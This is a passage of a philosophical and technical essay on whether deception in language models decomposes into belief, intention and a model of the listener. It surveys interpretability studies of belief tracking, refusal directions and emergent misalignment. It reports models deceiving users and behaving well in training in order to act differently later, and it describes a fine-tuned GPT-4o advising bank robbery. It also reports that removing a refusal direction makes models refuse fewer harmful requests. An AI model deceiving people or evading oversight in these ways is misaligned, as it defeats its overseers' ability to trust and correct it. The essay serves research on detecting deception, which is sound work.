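James Hampton and Jesse Prinz, among others, have answered the pet-fish argument. People have seen pet fish in bowls, so their goldfish prototype may come from memory rather than from combining PET with FISH. For unfamiliar combinations, they have no such memory and seem to build a new prototype from the old ones, adjusting it for what they know about the world. Fodor's side replied that, in this case, the old prototypes alone don't determine the new one. This seems right, but it shows only that the result depends on more than the parts, not that the concepts lack parts.

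Another response is to distinguish two things that both sides call a concept. *Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) describes a concept as both a component of reasoning and a means of accessing stored information. The component could have no parts, as Fodor thought, while the information it gives access to has plenty of structure. In a language model, this would mean that there is a single direction for deception and that activating it makes available what the model has learned about motives, false beliefs and getting caught. Whether a researcher reported one undivided concept or many parts would then depend on whether they looked only at the direction or also traced its effects.

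Queloz presents a more radical alternative, in which a concept gets its content from its links to other concepts. His earlier draft, *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, adapts Andy Clark's example of a robot that can only announce "The cat is on the mat" when it sees a cat on a mat. We would hesitate to say that the robot was thinking even that one thought. But links to other concepts are not parts, so it might be impossible to have the concept DECEIVE without having BELIEVE, even if DECEIVE does not contain BELIEVE.

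If atomism is right and we don't build concepts out of simpler ones, it is hard to see how we learn them. For years Fodor argued that most concepts are innate, which many people find absurd. This is less of a problem for atomism about neural networks, because training changes a network's weights in many small steps and could in principle produce an undivided direction for deception without assembling it from existing directions.

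### Testing Fodor's criteria on networks

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tried to turn these questions into experiments. They wrote four pass-or-fail tests for networks, based on conditions that Fodor set for concepts in 1998. They chose image recognition, where they could decide what the parts were.

Their images showed simple shapes and belonged to 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. The researchers used 1,000 training images per class and five image networks, three of them already trained on large collections of photographs. They used probes to check whether a network's activations contained a part such as "horizontal". To remove a part, they deleted the direction that best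 separated its values.

| Test | What a network had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change its label when, and only when, a relevant property of the image changed | About 98% correct |
| Types | Represent "horizontal" so that a probe trained on some classes also worked on others | About 75% correct after training on one class per value, higher with more classes |
| Modularity | Lose the layout when the researchers removed it, and keep shape and edge | Largely passed |
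| Causation | Stop telling apart classes that differed only in layout once the layout was gone | All five networks failed |

The grounding result was fairly robust. Even when 99 per cent of the training images in each class shared a colour, the pretrained networks still labelled about 75 per cent of recoloured images correctly, whereas guessing would get 5.6 per cent right.

The failure on causation is the most important result. After the removal, probes could no longer find the layout, but the classifier still distinguished classes by layout far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "oval" and "horizontal" and also have a separate, undivided representation of the combination, and that only the combined representation determines the label. The combination would then be an atom in Fodor's sense, even though the network also represents its supposed parts.

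The removal may also have been incomplete. The main results come from deleting a single direction, and when Lovering and Pavlick deleted more, performance fell on every property, including those they wanted to keep. Probes could detect parts in earlier layers than classes, as expected if networks build classes from parts. But until the final layer, an error about a part in an image mostly failed to predict the corresponding error about the image's class. They call this inconclusive, since two classifiers performing at chance will disagree even if they rely on the same information.

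These were favourable conditions for finding parts. The invented classes have exact definitions, which Fodor thought most ordinary words lack, and the experimenters knew every part in advance. The order of the parts also makes no difference, since an oval and horizontal figure is the same as a horizontal and oval one, whereas Ann deceiving Bob is different from Bob deceiving Ann. Passing all four tests would therefore have been weaker evidence about deception than it might seem. The failure on one test, even under these conditions, is a reason for caution about finding the parts of deception.

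Later work on language models has supplied some of what was missing. According to Vegner and colleagues, researchers have found "binding vectors", patterns that sufficiently large models use to track which property belongs to which person or thing. The Ann and Bob example requires this kind of mechanism, but the experiments used verbs whose subject and object cannot trade places, so they did not test the swap. Other researchers have extracted components that represent a task and have predictable effects when inserted into a new context.

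A 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, which Vegner and colleagues describe, also found a gap between having parts and using them. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on problems that recombined a set of hidden variables. They could read the variables off the model's activations, but the model did not use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed to solve those problems. It succeeded after the researchers added a second network that received the variables explicitly.

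### What parts of deception would predict

Swapping Ann and Bob can't reveal parts inside DECEIVE, but a different kind of variation might. If a mind builds the thought that Ann deceives Bob from reusable constituents, we can recognise them by their appearance in other thoughts. Likewise, if deception itself has parts, they should turn up in related concepts. Lying, bluffing, irony and keeping secrets are good places to look, because they resemble deception in some respects and not in others. With three candidate parts, chosen only for illustration, the pattern would be roughly this:

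| Candidate part | Lying | Bluffing at cards | Irony | Keeping a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking what the other person believes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conveying something one doesn't believe | Yes | Yes, by betting | Only on the surface | No |
| Aiming at a false belief | Yes | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

The table leads to testable predictions. A probe for aiming at a false belief, trained to separate lies from ironic remarks, should also separate a bluff from an honest bet. Removing the part that represents this aim should disrupt the model's handling of lies and bluffs but leave irony mostly intact, whereas removing the part that tracks beliefs should harm all four. If the model has an undivided element for each concept, there is no reason to expect this pattern. Removing one element might affect only one concept, or several, depending on how often they occur together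 in the training text.

Researchers would have to control for vocabulary, since stories about lies and bluffs share words like "pretend" and "fool". They could include stories in which honest characters use the same words, such as a detective explaining how a fraud worked.

The most informative cases would be combinations that have no common name. For example, a speaker may tell the truth expecting that nobody will believe it. She tracks her listener's beliefs and aims at a false one, but says only what she believes. A model that had learned the parts from lies, irony and secrets should be able to combine them in this new way, and removing either the tracking or the aim should stop it from doing so. The experiment would test Hadley's strong systematicity only if the model's training text contained no such cases.

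## Analysing deception into belief, intention and a model of the listener

Philosophers have proposed several candidate parts of deception. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the deceiver must intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief, and must know or believe that it is false. Some philosophers add that the deceiver must do this by providing evidence, since drugging someone into a false belief doesn't seem to be deception.

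These conditions look like parts because each can change while the others stay the same. If the speaker believes what she is trying to get across, she is informing her listener, even if she is wrong. If she misleads him by accident, it is a misunderstanding, and if he doesn't fall for it, she has only attempted to deceive him. Similarly, a shape can have the equal sides of a square without its right angles, or the right angles without the equal sides.

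### Cases that strain the definition

This definition has counterexamples. The last condition in the table is part of the definition of lying, but people often assume that deception requires it too.

| Proposed condition | Difficult case | What philosophers make of it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim gains a false belief | Someone hides a newspaper so that a friend never learns of a distant earthquake | Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as deception; others say it only keeps the friend ignorant |
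| The deceiver acts intentionally | Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects one on C. S. Lewis | Chisholm and Feehan allow unintentional deception; many others call this misleading |
| The deceiver thinks the belief is false | Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it is dangerous | Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver does not think the belief true |
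| The deceiver creates the evidence | Andrew convinces Ben that England has vampires by giving him somebody else's book on the subject | The condition rules this out, though it would count if Andrew had written the book |
| The deceiver says something untrue | John asks Mary if she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week; she truthfully replies that he has been ill for a fortnight, but she had a date with him last night | Mary has not lied, but if John draws the wrong conclusion, she has deceived him |

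Michael is close to bullshitting, which means talking without caring whether what one says is true. A language model that praises a poem without having assessed it would be doing something similar. A detector that compares the model's statements with its beliefs would miss this, because the model has no belief about the poem that its praise could contradict.

Mary's case suggests that checking facts is not enough to detect deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks for misleading output from language models. All 50 tested for false content, nine tested for omissions, and only three touched on misleading with true statements. Most of what researchers know about deception in language models therefore concerns false statements.

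Lying isn't a part of deception either. Carson describes a student who denies cheating, even though the dean already knows the truth, because the dean punishes only those who confess. The student arguably lies without trying to deceive anyone.

Despite the disputes, the core of the concept is fairly stable. In the cases that worry AI developers, the deceiver aims to give the listener a belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. To do this, the deceiver needs some representation of what the listener believes now and how they will react. The candidate parts are therefore the deceiver's own belief, an intention, and a model of the listener. The false belief is the listener's, so researchers can't find it by examining the deceiver.

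Shi and colleagues give similar requirements for strategic deception. The system must have an objective, represent that misleading the recipient would advance it, and choose its output on that basis. One of their examples is a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might say this because it lacks accurate information, because it has learned to agree with users, or because it has the objective of keeping the user engaged. Only the third case is strategic deception, although the model's statement is the same in all three.

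### A definition in terms of behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues put the philosophical definition into mathematical form in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. She knows which, but her opponent does not. She chooses to defend or retreat. Her opponent sees her choice and decides whether to attack, which he wants to do only if she is weak. She gains 2 points if he doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

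Her best policy is always to defend, and his is to attack only if she retreats. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending, whereas retreating would bring an attack and leave her with 1. The definition applies to her as follows:

- **Belief.** An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently on observing that it is false. The opponent holds back and would have attacked if he had seen that she was weak, so he falsely believes that she is strong.
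- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the opponent were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. She therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
- **Deception.** One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the first agent does not share that belief. A weak signaller who defends meets all three conditions.

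This defines deception the way we define a square, by a list of conditions that must all hold, and a computer program can check them. But the conditions concern what agents would do in other circumstances, not what is inside them. The signaller's policy is simply "always defend", which a machine could follow without representing the opponent. The definition also implies that the signaller has no belief about her own strength, since she would act the same way whatever she had observed.

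*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the definition of intention further and uses it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. This helps decide whether a model is deceptive, but it can't show how the model deceives.

Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception from tactical deception, a distinction the formal definition leaves out. A dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. This is conditioned deception if the dog has learned only that whining gets the door opened, and tactical deception if it whines because of the effect on its owner's mind. An experimenter could tell the two apart by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for the tactical kind, so their definition requires a model of the listener.

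### Parts and preconditions

Researchers who want to detect strategic deception have also broken it down into capacities that a language model would need: a model of the world, a model of itself, a model of the user, the pursuit of long-term goals, and the ability to hide its reasoning from its overseers. This breakdown is a useful research plan because language models already have some of these capacities to some degree, and researchers can study each one separately. However, some of the capacities are preconditions for deceiving rather than parts of the concept of deception.

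The language model's representation of the user is the strongest candidate for a part of deception, because deceiving the user means trying to influence what they believe. The model's own belief about the fact it is lying about is also a part, but the rest of its world model is a precondition for almost anything it does.

Deception requires a goal, but not a long-term one; the goal can be as immediate as getting through the next question. Long-term goals matter for one especially dangerous kind of deception, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. Deception in general doesn't require a self-model either. A model must distinguish training from deployment to carry out that plan, but not to mislead a customer about a refund.

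If somebody is reading a model's reasoning, the model needs hidden reasoning to get away with deception. But a model that wrote out its plan to mislead a user would still be deceiving the user, who doesn't see the plan.

A missing precondition can rule out an act just as a missing part can, so a developer could gain some reassurance from finding that a model cannot plan ahead or recognise a test. Finding that it can do these things is much less informative, because honest assistants also plan ahead and keep track of what their users know.

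### How language models track what a character believes

Researchers have made the most progress on the model of the listener. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how three language models answer questions about what characters in very short stories believe. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what the cup contains according to Carla, the model should answer "coffee", but according to Bob, it should answer "unknown".

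The model finds Carla's answer in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its type. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". The activation there now records that the second drink goes with the second character and the second container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. It then looks back for the drink with matching labels and retrieves the label "second drink".
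4. It uses this label to look back again, and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the two retrievals a lookback. The method works like a numbered cloakroom ticket, with one half left on the coat and the other kept by the owner. It suits a language model because the model processes the story before it reaches the question.

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on two stories and copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first. The answer to the first story was coffee, the second drink mentioned. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, and its answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Copying the activation after layer 56 changed the first story's answer from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the word by that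 point.

Copying the activation between layers 34 and 52, however, changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both stories. The four steps predict this result, because at these layers the activation carries the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. This is strong evidence for the four steps, because it is hard to think of another reason for the model to say "beer".

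They tested the second step by swapping the activations at the two drinks for those from a story with the same events in the opposite order. The model then chose the other drink, and the effect was clearest in layers 33 to 38.

Some stories also state that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should know about the coffee. For these, the model uses a third lookback. Copying the activations of the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were copied, as one would expect if each place held half of the information the lookback needs. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this lookback retrieves.

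The experiments cover only stories that the models answered correctly, and most of the stories follow one template, although the researchers also found the mechanism in a second dataset. Within those limits, the mechanism is better tested than the car detector in InceptionV1. It does very well on prediction, and it does well on independence because the researchers also found it in stories that contain no deception.

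The mechanism may not be specific to beliefs, however. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that a small set of directions, which they call a slot, stores the colour. Replacing the slot's contents had 89 to 95 per cent as much effect on answers about reality as on answers about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't record whether the colour is the one Anna believes or the real one. A separate set of directions, the router, selects between the two when the model reaches the question.

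The model also uses the same slot for beliefs it has to infer from what a character saw. So tracking a belief itself seems to have two parts, a general-purpose store and a selector. Steele and colleagues used simple sentences, mostly about colours, and studied the mechanism mainly in models with about 7 billion parameters. If the result holds more widely, removing the store would damage much more than deception, so the selector is a more promising target for interfering with a model's ability to reason about false beliefs.

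### From a character's belief to the model's own

A model can track Bob's belief without having any beliefs itself, because Bob's belief is a fact about the story. A reader can likewise follow it without agreeing with Bob. The "reality" in Steele and colleagues' experiment is also only what the text states about an imaginary cup. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the model believes anything, and Prakash and colleagues warn against reading their own results as evidence of human-like thought or intention.

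Deceiving a user also differs from answering questions about Bob in other ways. Nobody tells the model what the user has seen, so it must infer this from the user's messages. It must also choose its words for their effect on the user's beliefs. The models in these experiments only had to report beliefs and had no incentive to change them.

Williams and colleagues say that for a representation to count as a belief, the model must also use it, so that changing the representation changes behaviour in a way that fits its content. They cite Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who propose four criteria and say that the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

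Intention is the least understood of the three candidate parts. Williams and colleagues point out that a model could represent the same proposition as something it believes or as something it intends to bring about, and that researchers have hardly investigated how models might mark the difference. For example, "the user thinks the code is safe" could be an observation about the user or the aim of a deception, and finding a representation of the proposition would not tell us which.

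### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can yet say with confidence what a model believes. On their view, a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has one helps us predict what it will do. If we know any two of what an agent believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. This works well with animals, because we usually know that they want to eat, mate or escape. We don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In ordinary conversation it only produces text, so we can't check its statements against other behaviour. If it contradicts itself, we have no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

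Role-play makes intention harder to identify, because an actor who plays a liar isn't trying to fool the audience. MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false reassurance, but also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the model what sort of person would write such prompts, it commonly guessed an AI safety researcher. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) excludes cases in which the person who wrote the prompt supplied the deceptive plan.

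A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to give its real identity. The researchers conclude that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its false statements were honest mistakes.

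They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, and rejected this because it easily stopped pretending when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". But a model that was just following instructions might behave the same way, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end, whereas "You are Qwen" does not. Even this simple case therefore has two reasonable interpretations, which supports their main point.

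A model can also be in a state between sincere belief and pretence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models that adopted personas with the worldview of another period. The personas only partly shifted the models' internal representations of what is true, so the models were neither plainly honest nor plainly deceptive. If belief comes in degrees, "does not share the belief" can't be a simple yes-or-no condition, and deception may also be a matter of degree rather than a concept with exact conditions.

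### Cases that can still be tested

Despite these difficulties, an experimenter can control some of the unknowns. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that a model can work out what a customer is entitled to, and only then looks for lies about it, which excludes simple ignorance as an explanation. The researchers also looked for information about the correct entitlement in two models' activations. This signal was similar under honest and deceptive instructions when the customer asked the question, but weaker under deceptive instructions at the final decision.

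The researchers rightly decline to call this signal a belief. It might weaken because the model is suppressing what it knows, which would be deception, or because the instructions have changed what it takes to be true, which would be another case like Qwen.

A model's actions can help distinguish between these explanations. Smith and colleagues mention models that other researchers trained to treat the user as having a particular gender but not to reveal this directly. The hidden information still affected the models' behaviour, which is better evidence of a belief than anything they said when questioned. Coding agents and other models that use software tools give researchers more actions to compare with what the models say.

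Games offer a way to test lie detectors without labelling individual lies. Smith and colleagues suggest having two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying. Each should win about half the time, so if one receives a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector works. The rules also set the players' goals, which makes it easier to infer their beliefs from their moves, although a model could still treat the game as fiction.

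Such a game could also test whether tracking beliefs is part of deception. Suppose a model is selling a car with a fault, and the buyer may or may not have seen the mechanic's report. Researchers could leave the text unchanged and copy in activations from a conversation in which the buyer had read the report. A model that deceives by tracking the buyer's beliefs should then stop denying the fault, because the denial could no longer work, whereas a model that has only learned to deny faults should keep denying it.

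## The view that each concept has a single direction

A model that lies to a buyer about a faulty car might use a single direction for deceiving, with the same role whatever the lie is about, rather than separate representations of its own belief, the buyer's belief and an intention. A researcher could then tell from a single score how strongly the model was deceiving someone, and change the behaviour by changing the score. Similarly, a thermostat measures and controls a room's temperature without information about individual air molecules.

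There are good reasons to expect networks to represent a concept with a single direction. If many later steps in the computation depend on whether the model is misleading someone, working this out once and storing the answer takes less computation than working it out each time. A direction is a convenient place to store the answer, because a neuron in a later layer can read it with the weighted sum it computes anyway. Training also doesn't require a definition of deception, which philosophers have struggled to give, because it keeps whatever improves the model's output.

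### Three claims about directions

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates the weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis and adds an assumption that people often make without stating it. Smith, who later led the work on deception detectors, calls this the monosemanticity assumption. The three claims have different consequences for deception:

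| Claim | What it implies about deception |
|---|---|
| Weak form: networks represent some or many features as directions | Deception may have a direction |
| Strong form: networks represent all or nearly all features as directions | If the model represents deception at all, it almost certainly has a direction |
| Monosemanticity: each direction has one meaning that people can understand | A direction for deception would be recognisable as such and would stand for nothing else |

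Smith considered the weak form well supported. He later commented that he meant only that one can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of directions that represent something. Such examples are weak evidence for the strong form, because most of the field's tools look for directions and would miss anything stored differently.

The strong form could be true even if monosemanticity were false. Smith's example is a counter that records how many times a computer program has repeated a step. A network could store such a counter as a direction, but it would not correspond to anything in the text, and only someone who understood the whole procedure could interpret it. It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. For example, "dog" seems simple, but "greyhound" might be simpler.

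Smith thinks the strong form and monosemanticity are both probably false as general claims. If both were true, a developer could catalogue every direction in a model and check whether any of them was dangerous.

The days of the week are a clear counterexample to the idea that every concept lies along a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that two language models arrange the days in order around a circle. Specifying a position on a circle takes two numbers. With Monday at the top, for instance, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, so height alone can't tell them apart. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circle to add days to a date. The result doesn't make it much less likely that deception has a single direction, because deception has no cycle comparable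 to the week.

### What controls a refusal

The best-known evidence for a single direction concerns refusal, in which a chatbot declines a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one difference-in-means direction in each model was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result is impressive because the harmful requests have little else in common.

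Later work found that refusal has more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identified several directions that control refusal independently of one another. It also identified families of directions in which any mixture with positive weights also controls refusal. The paper showed that two perpendicular directions can still interact, because a change along one can alter the other in later layers, so counting mechanisms is harder than counting perpendicular directions.

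Chatbots also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as questions with missing information or tasks they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, covering several reasons for declining. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

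Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the three models refused, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied. The direction derived from questions that treat a chatbot as human produced replies about not being human, while the one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

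Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for the components of these directions. They found a small set of latents that all types of refusal share, plus many others that are specific to a subject or style. They conclude that the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely the same latents. Some of the shared latents also seemed to represent harm in one dataset and a lack of ability in another, which casts some doubt on the assumption that each direction has one meaning.

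Models seem to represent the judgement that a request is harmful separately from the decision to refuse it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found a direction for each and showed that the two have separate effects. A model can therefore fail to refuse a request that it still represents as harmful. Harmfulness looks more like one of several reasons for refusing than a part of refusal itself, because a chatbot can also decline for lack of information, which requires no judgement about harm.

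The refusal direction may therefore represent the decision to refuse and not the reasons for it, in which case studying it wouldn't explain why a model refuses some requests and not others. Refusal is also an easier case than deception, because developers train models to refuse and the refusals tend to use stock phrases. Lies can take almost any form, and developers don't usually train models to lie.

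### OpenAI's persona features

A broader tendency can also depend heavily on one direction. Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code caused it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated what had changed inside the model. The team, mostly at OpenAI, worked in four steps:

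1. **Fine-tuning.** They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure or insecure code.
2. **Comparison.** They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o as it was before its chat training. They measured each latent's average activation on a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 that had increased most.
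3. **Steering.** They added each of these latents' directions to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. They limited the strength so that at most 10 per cent of the replies were incoherent.
4. **Interpretation.** They read the passages that activated these ten latents most strongly and labelled the latents accordingly.

The test consisted of 44 questions, mostly unrelated to the training data. Another model graded the answers and counted those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, but training on wrong answers caused it in every area. One copy, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which suggests that the model hadn't merely learned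 to joke, since many of the obviously wrong answers were cartoonish.

Wang and colleagues called the most powerful latent the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it produced replies in the style of a comic-book villain. It was also active on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unscrupulous character, and it distinguished them from ordinary prompts (AUC 0.96) and from other attempts to get around a chatbot's rules (AUC 0.93). These results support the idea that the latent represents a type of character and not just unpleasant subject matter.

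The next three latents concerned sarcasm: sarcastic advice, satire, and sarcastic remarks in fiction. The other six covered what not to do, conflict in fiction, miscellaneous narration, understatement, scathing reviews, and first-person stories. Many of the ten were active over long stretches of text and not just on particular words, as we would expect if they represented an intention to mislead.

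The table gives the percentage of replies with each fault. Each column is based on its own set of questions. The bad advice in the second row is about maths, science, health and cars.

| Model | Misaligned overall | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors | Satirical or absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on bad advice | 56–71 | 83–96 | 61–92 | 0–14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 20 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
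| Steered with toxic persona | 57 | 54 | 0 | 1 |
| Steered with sarcastic advice | 43 | 76 | 0 | 18 |
| Steered with satire | 38 | 43 | 22 | 39 |
| Steered with sarcasm in fiction | 23 | 78 | 18 | 59 |

The remaining six latents raised overall misalignment to between 6 and 15 per cent. Adding the toxic persona direction alone caused about as much misalignment as thousands of examples of bad advice. Subtracting this direction from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

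The increase in the latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Activation rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared only with 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Wang and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for why fine-tuning strengthens this direction. Adding the direction alone to the original model made the wrong answers in the training data more probable. Fine-tuning can therefore fit the bad advice partly by strengthening the direction, which also makes the model act like a villain in other ways. The effect was easy to reverse. A model trained on insecure code returned almost to normal after training on 120 examples of secure code.

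Other models have similar directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in four open-weight models and found that steering with single latents caused misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

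### What the toxic persona leaves out

These results are strong evidence that a broad, abstract tendency can depend heavily on a single direction. However, steering with the toxic persona reproduces only some of the effects of fine-tuning. It caused many illegal recommendations but no factual errors, while the models trained on bad advice made factual errors most of the time. Those models were trained to give wrong answers, so their factual errors may not have depended on the toxic persona. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that none of the ten latents matched the pattern of faults in any fine-tuned model.

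Fine-tuning also weakens other directions. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent that seems to represent the chatbot's usual helpful manner. Its activation fell more than any other latent's, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every fine-tuned model. Many of the latents that reduced misalignment when restored caused little of it when researchers suppressed them in the original model. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve both strengthening one character and losing another that would have suppressed it.

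The toxic persona isn't a direction for deception in general either. In one test, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that required tools it didn't have and counted how often it answered confidently anyway. Steering with the toxic persona did not make such answers more frequent, although steering with a separate "deception" latent did.

In a follow-up experiment, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied one model with emergent misalignment and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, a form of sycophancy. They estimated how much each latent had contributed to the bad replies, and the same latent ranked highest for both models. They called it "provocative" because in ordinary text it activated on heated political argument. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and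 undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, more than any other latent they tried.

This latent seems to be an ingredient that misalignment and sycophancy share, as the reuse test requires, so it would be a mistake to label it as either one. But steering a model strongly towards extreme language might make it endorse extreme beliefs even if sycophantic replies normally arise in some other way. The estimates of how much each latent contributes to actual replies reduce this worry, although they are approximate.

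### A car detector is one unit too

A single direction for deception in a language model would not be evidence that deception has no parts. The car detector in InceptionV1 is a single neuron, but it computes its output from detectors for wheels, windows and bodywork. We can read that output without knowing anything about wheels, and later neurons can use it without input from the wheel detector.

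Smith makes a similar point about a feature for recognising Arabic. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" describes where the network stores the result, but not how it computes it. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, which would be a very different mechanism. Similarly, a deception direction might depend on a comparison between the model's output and what it represents as true, or on little more than the vocabulary of crime fiction.

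The two views conflict only if the single-direction view includes the claim that the direction has no represented parts, which would be close to Fodor's view of concepts as atoms. A network could compute such a direction from thousands of small cues, none of which corresponds to a belief, an intention or anything else that the network uses elsewhere. To find out whether a direction has represented parts, researchers have to trace what the network computes it from. Wang and colleagues did not do this for the toxic persona, and suggest that researchers may need to investigate circuits.

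### One direction can be a mixture

A direction can have parts in another sense, because a sum of several directions is also a direction. Suppose the first number in the three-number activations used earlier represents the warmth of a reply, and the second represents agreement with the user. If sycophantic replies average 3 more on warmth and 4 more on agreement than other replies, the difference in means gives the same direction as before, (0.6, 0.8, 0). This direction could detect sycophancy well, and steering along it could make a model more sycophantic, even if the model had no representation of sycophancy beyond warmth and agreement.

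A researcher also cannot tell from the single score which ingredient is responsible for it. A cold reply that agrees with everything, (1, 5, 1), scores 0.6 + 4.0 = 4.6, and a very warm reply that agrees with little, (5, 2, 1), scores 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6.

Latents from a sparse autoencoder can be mixtures too. Smith imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. An autoencoder with a large enough dictionary might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. The "red circle" latent would respond only to red circles and look simple, even though the network represents a red circle by combining its directions for red and circle. The toxic persona latent could be such a mixture, since it came from a dictionary of 2.1 million latents.

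Engels and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a feature with several dimensions is really several features. It can be divided if, after a suitable rotation, its components vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might, or if some components are never active together, as with breeds of dog. The first case roughly matches the idea of parts, and the second the idea of kinds. The parts of deception probably don't vary independently, because a speaker who aims to mislead usually also keeps track of what the listener believes. A purely statistical test could therefore wrongly classify them as one feature.

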